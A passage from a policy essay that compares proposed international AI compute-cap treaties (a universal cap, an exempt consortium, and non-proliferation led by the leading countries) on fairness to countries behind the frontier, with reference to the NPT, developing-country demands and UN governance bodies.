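An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is stricter with the leaders. It uses the same figure of 10^24 but bans possessing and using models above it as well as developing them. The leading companies would have to switch off their best products. They would lose much of the advantage of having started early, although they would keep their chips and expertise. Their governments would therefore have a strong reason not to sign. The nuclear powers have similarly refused to join the treaty that would make them disarm.

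The leaders would sacrifice something under either draft. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs gives up the American lead in AI. An American company and a Brazilian minister could each sincerely say that the cap hurt them most, because the company would compare its position with the models it had planned to build and the minister would compare Brazil's position with America's.

### An exempt consortium

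A second design bans everyone except one international body from training models above the cap. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) made the body part of a wider plan and had it enforce the cap. Miotti's treaty text, published at about the same time, names no exempt consortium, but it provides for negotiations on an agency that would study very powerful systems. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely.

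No single country would have the privilege under this design, which is an improvement on the NPT. But the government of whichever country hosted the consortium's computers could seize them in a crisis. Much would also depend on the consortium's own rules. If the founding members decided who could join, or gave themselves most of the votes, they would become a closed group of privileged states that shared a laboratory. In *Taking control*, the first country to adopt a cap drafts the treaty, and most major AI powers sign within a year of the British AI safety summit of November 2023. Nobody followed that timetable, but it would have left most governments to accept or refuse a text written by others.

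### Non-proliferation led by the leaders

In the third design, the countries that are ahead continue to develop advanced AI and cooperate to stop others from catching up. The Diffusion rule was a version of this run by one country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a narrower version aimed mainly at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Few governments would object to that purpose, but the chip tracking it involves could also be used against a peaceful country that was only behind in developing AI.

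An equal cap could turn into this design under pressure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap signed by China and the members of NATO, who then press other states to join. He proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider begins to build one, he argues, the signatories should have time "to stay ahead". Members that had stopped for safety would then start again to protect their lead.

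The table applies the six questions for unequal rules to the three designs.

| | Cap on everyone | Cap with an exempt consortium | Non-proliferation by the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the line track a relevant difference? | Roughly, since compute is a stand-in for danger | Yes, if the consortium really is safer | Weakly, since being ahead does not make a country careful |
| Who carries the burden? | Everyone, but latecomers lose the chance to catch up | Every national project | Countries that are behind |
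| Can a party change class? | All have the same training limit, but the council chooses its members | By joining, on the founders' terms | Only if the leaders agree |
| Is there a review or an end date? | It lasts until the council agrees to relax it | The agency may lift the ban on evidence of safety | Not unless the leaders add one |
| Did those bound have a say? | Mainly the United States and China | Depends on who drafts and votes | No |
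| Is the rule applied evenly? | Yes for new training, but old models stay in use | Depends on the host and the staff | Allies are likely to do better |

Treaty drafters have given the fourth question too little attention. Finke looked at nine earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify when AI development could safely continue. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both council members must agree to relax the cap, so either China or the United States alone could keep the rest of the world below 10^24 indefinitely. A fixed term gives countries outside the council some bargaining power, provided they vote on the renewal.

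### Does the danger justify it?

Scher and colleagues would answer most complaints about fairness by arguing that preventing a catastrophe matters more. They regard a single superintelligence, whoever builds it, as comparable to a large nuclear war. If they are right, Kenyans have as much to gain from the ban as Americans, and a treaty that let some countries build a superintelligence would protect nobody.

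The danger of superintelligence supports a cap on everyone far better than it supports the Diffusion rule. A nuclear weapon in a new country adds to a danger that already exists, whereas no one has yet built a superintelligence, and the companies most likely to do so are in the leading countries. A rule that limits Malaysia while letting those companies continue restrains the wrong party first. Defenders of the rule must also assume that a leader with a safe margin will use the time to be careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Holding back rivals could lengthen that period, but the world is safer only if the leader slows down, and the Diffusion rule did not require American companies to do so.

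### Sharing the benefits

All three designs can offer something to the countries they hold back. Miotti's Article VII has the parties collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. His Article IX has them negotiate in good faith to stop an AI arms race, in words that closely follow Article VI of the NPT. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's, including its promise of peaceful benefits, and suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining.

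An AI treaty modeled on the nuclear bargain would probably repeat its weakness, which is that a promise of "effective measures" in "good faith" sets no amount and no deadline. Fifty years later, the parties could still be arguing about whether anyone had broken that promise, while the limits on training would be exact and open to inspection.

The type of benefit matters too. A country that receives access to a model over the internet depends on a provider that can cut it off within hours. Giving the country chips and trained engineers makes it less dependent but also better able to break the treaty. Nuclear negotiators face the same problem with uranium enrichment. AI negotiators have more options, because much of what poorer countries want requires far fewer than 10^24 operations. A model that forecasts crop disease or translates between Yoruba and English, for example, could be trained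 well below the cap.

*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) argues that closing the gap is a legal duty rather than charity, because states that joined the UN covenant on economic and social rights agreed to cooperate internationally. It proposes four tests of a fair arrangement: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries build up their own capacity. Miotti's article addresses only the first. A treaty that addressed all four would have to specify sums of money, amounts of computing power and committee seats.

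### What countries behind the frontier ask for

The governments concerned have mostly asked for access and a voice, and have said much less about a right to build the most powerful models. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, collects several of their statements. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that the benefits of AI must reach the regions that most lack computing power, talent, data and money. He asked for shared standards, open-source systems, technology transfer and financial help. This is milder than India's language about nuclear weapons, perhaps because India still hopes to buy AI chips.

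The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, made more specific demands in March 2025. Iraq, speaking for the group, asked for AI talks with two tracks. Governments alone would discuss regulation and standards in the first, and companies, scientists and campaigners would join the second to discuss technical and ethical questions. The group also opposed making the talks part of existing meetings.

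In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, treat chips as central to the complaint. They write that the first barrier to governing AI is a lack of infrastructure, not of laws, and that American export controls turn computing power into a means of governing other countries. By their count, Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States more than 4,400. They want developing countries to have the means to test models, build datasets and obtain computing power, more than a say in making the rules.

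They write from a country that American controls target, and they praise China's own initiatives, so their argument may be self-interested. But they concede that relying on Chinese cloud services and models also risks dependence. China complains of exclusion from American chips, but Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would give it one of two vetoes over everyone else's training runs. China received a similar privilege under the NPT, after first opposing such a treaty.

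Cai and Guan also doubt that developing countries will act as a bloc. India, Brazil and the Gulf states want to build their own industries, while many smaller countries care more about electricity and basic services. For most of them, problems such as unreliable power supplies are more urgent than the catastrophic risks of frontier models. They might still accept inspections under a treaty justified wholly by those risks, but they would probably expect more in return than a government that considered the risks urgent.

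American officials have also argued against restrictions that would fall on their own companies. In Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance said that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A second-tier country could have made the same objection to the Diffusion rule, which had not yet been rescinded.

### Who is in the room

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state may take part in the Dialogue, which is planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's forty members.

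Neither body can bind anyone. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the most influence in forums like the General Assembly, whose decisions have little force, and the least in the technical committees and export-control arrangements whose decisions governments and companies have to follow. China has proposed another body, a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, which was still in preparation in mid-2026.

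The United States and China, the governments that could agree a cap, are holding separate talks. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Reuters. Starting with the two leading powers is sensible, as it was for the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and a meeting of 193 governments would be a poor place to settle how inspectors should examine a chip. But India, Brazil, Nigeria and the European Union are not part of the dialogue, and any rule it produced would bind them in practice if the two powers also controlled the supply of chips.

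Scher and colleagues' draft makes a small provision for this problem by letting the council invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information. But the council chooses whom to invite, and those invited cannot vote. The Group of 77 has requested a track in which governments negotiate the rules themselves, which would give these parties a considerably larger say. The non-aligned states at Geneva had at least that much say when they won Article VI, but they still could not get a deadline included in it.
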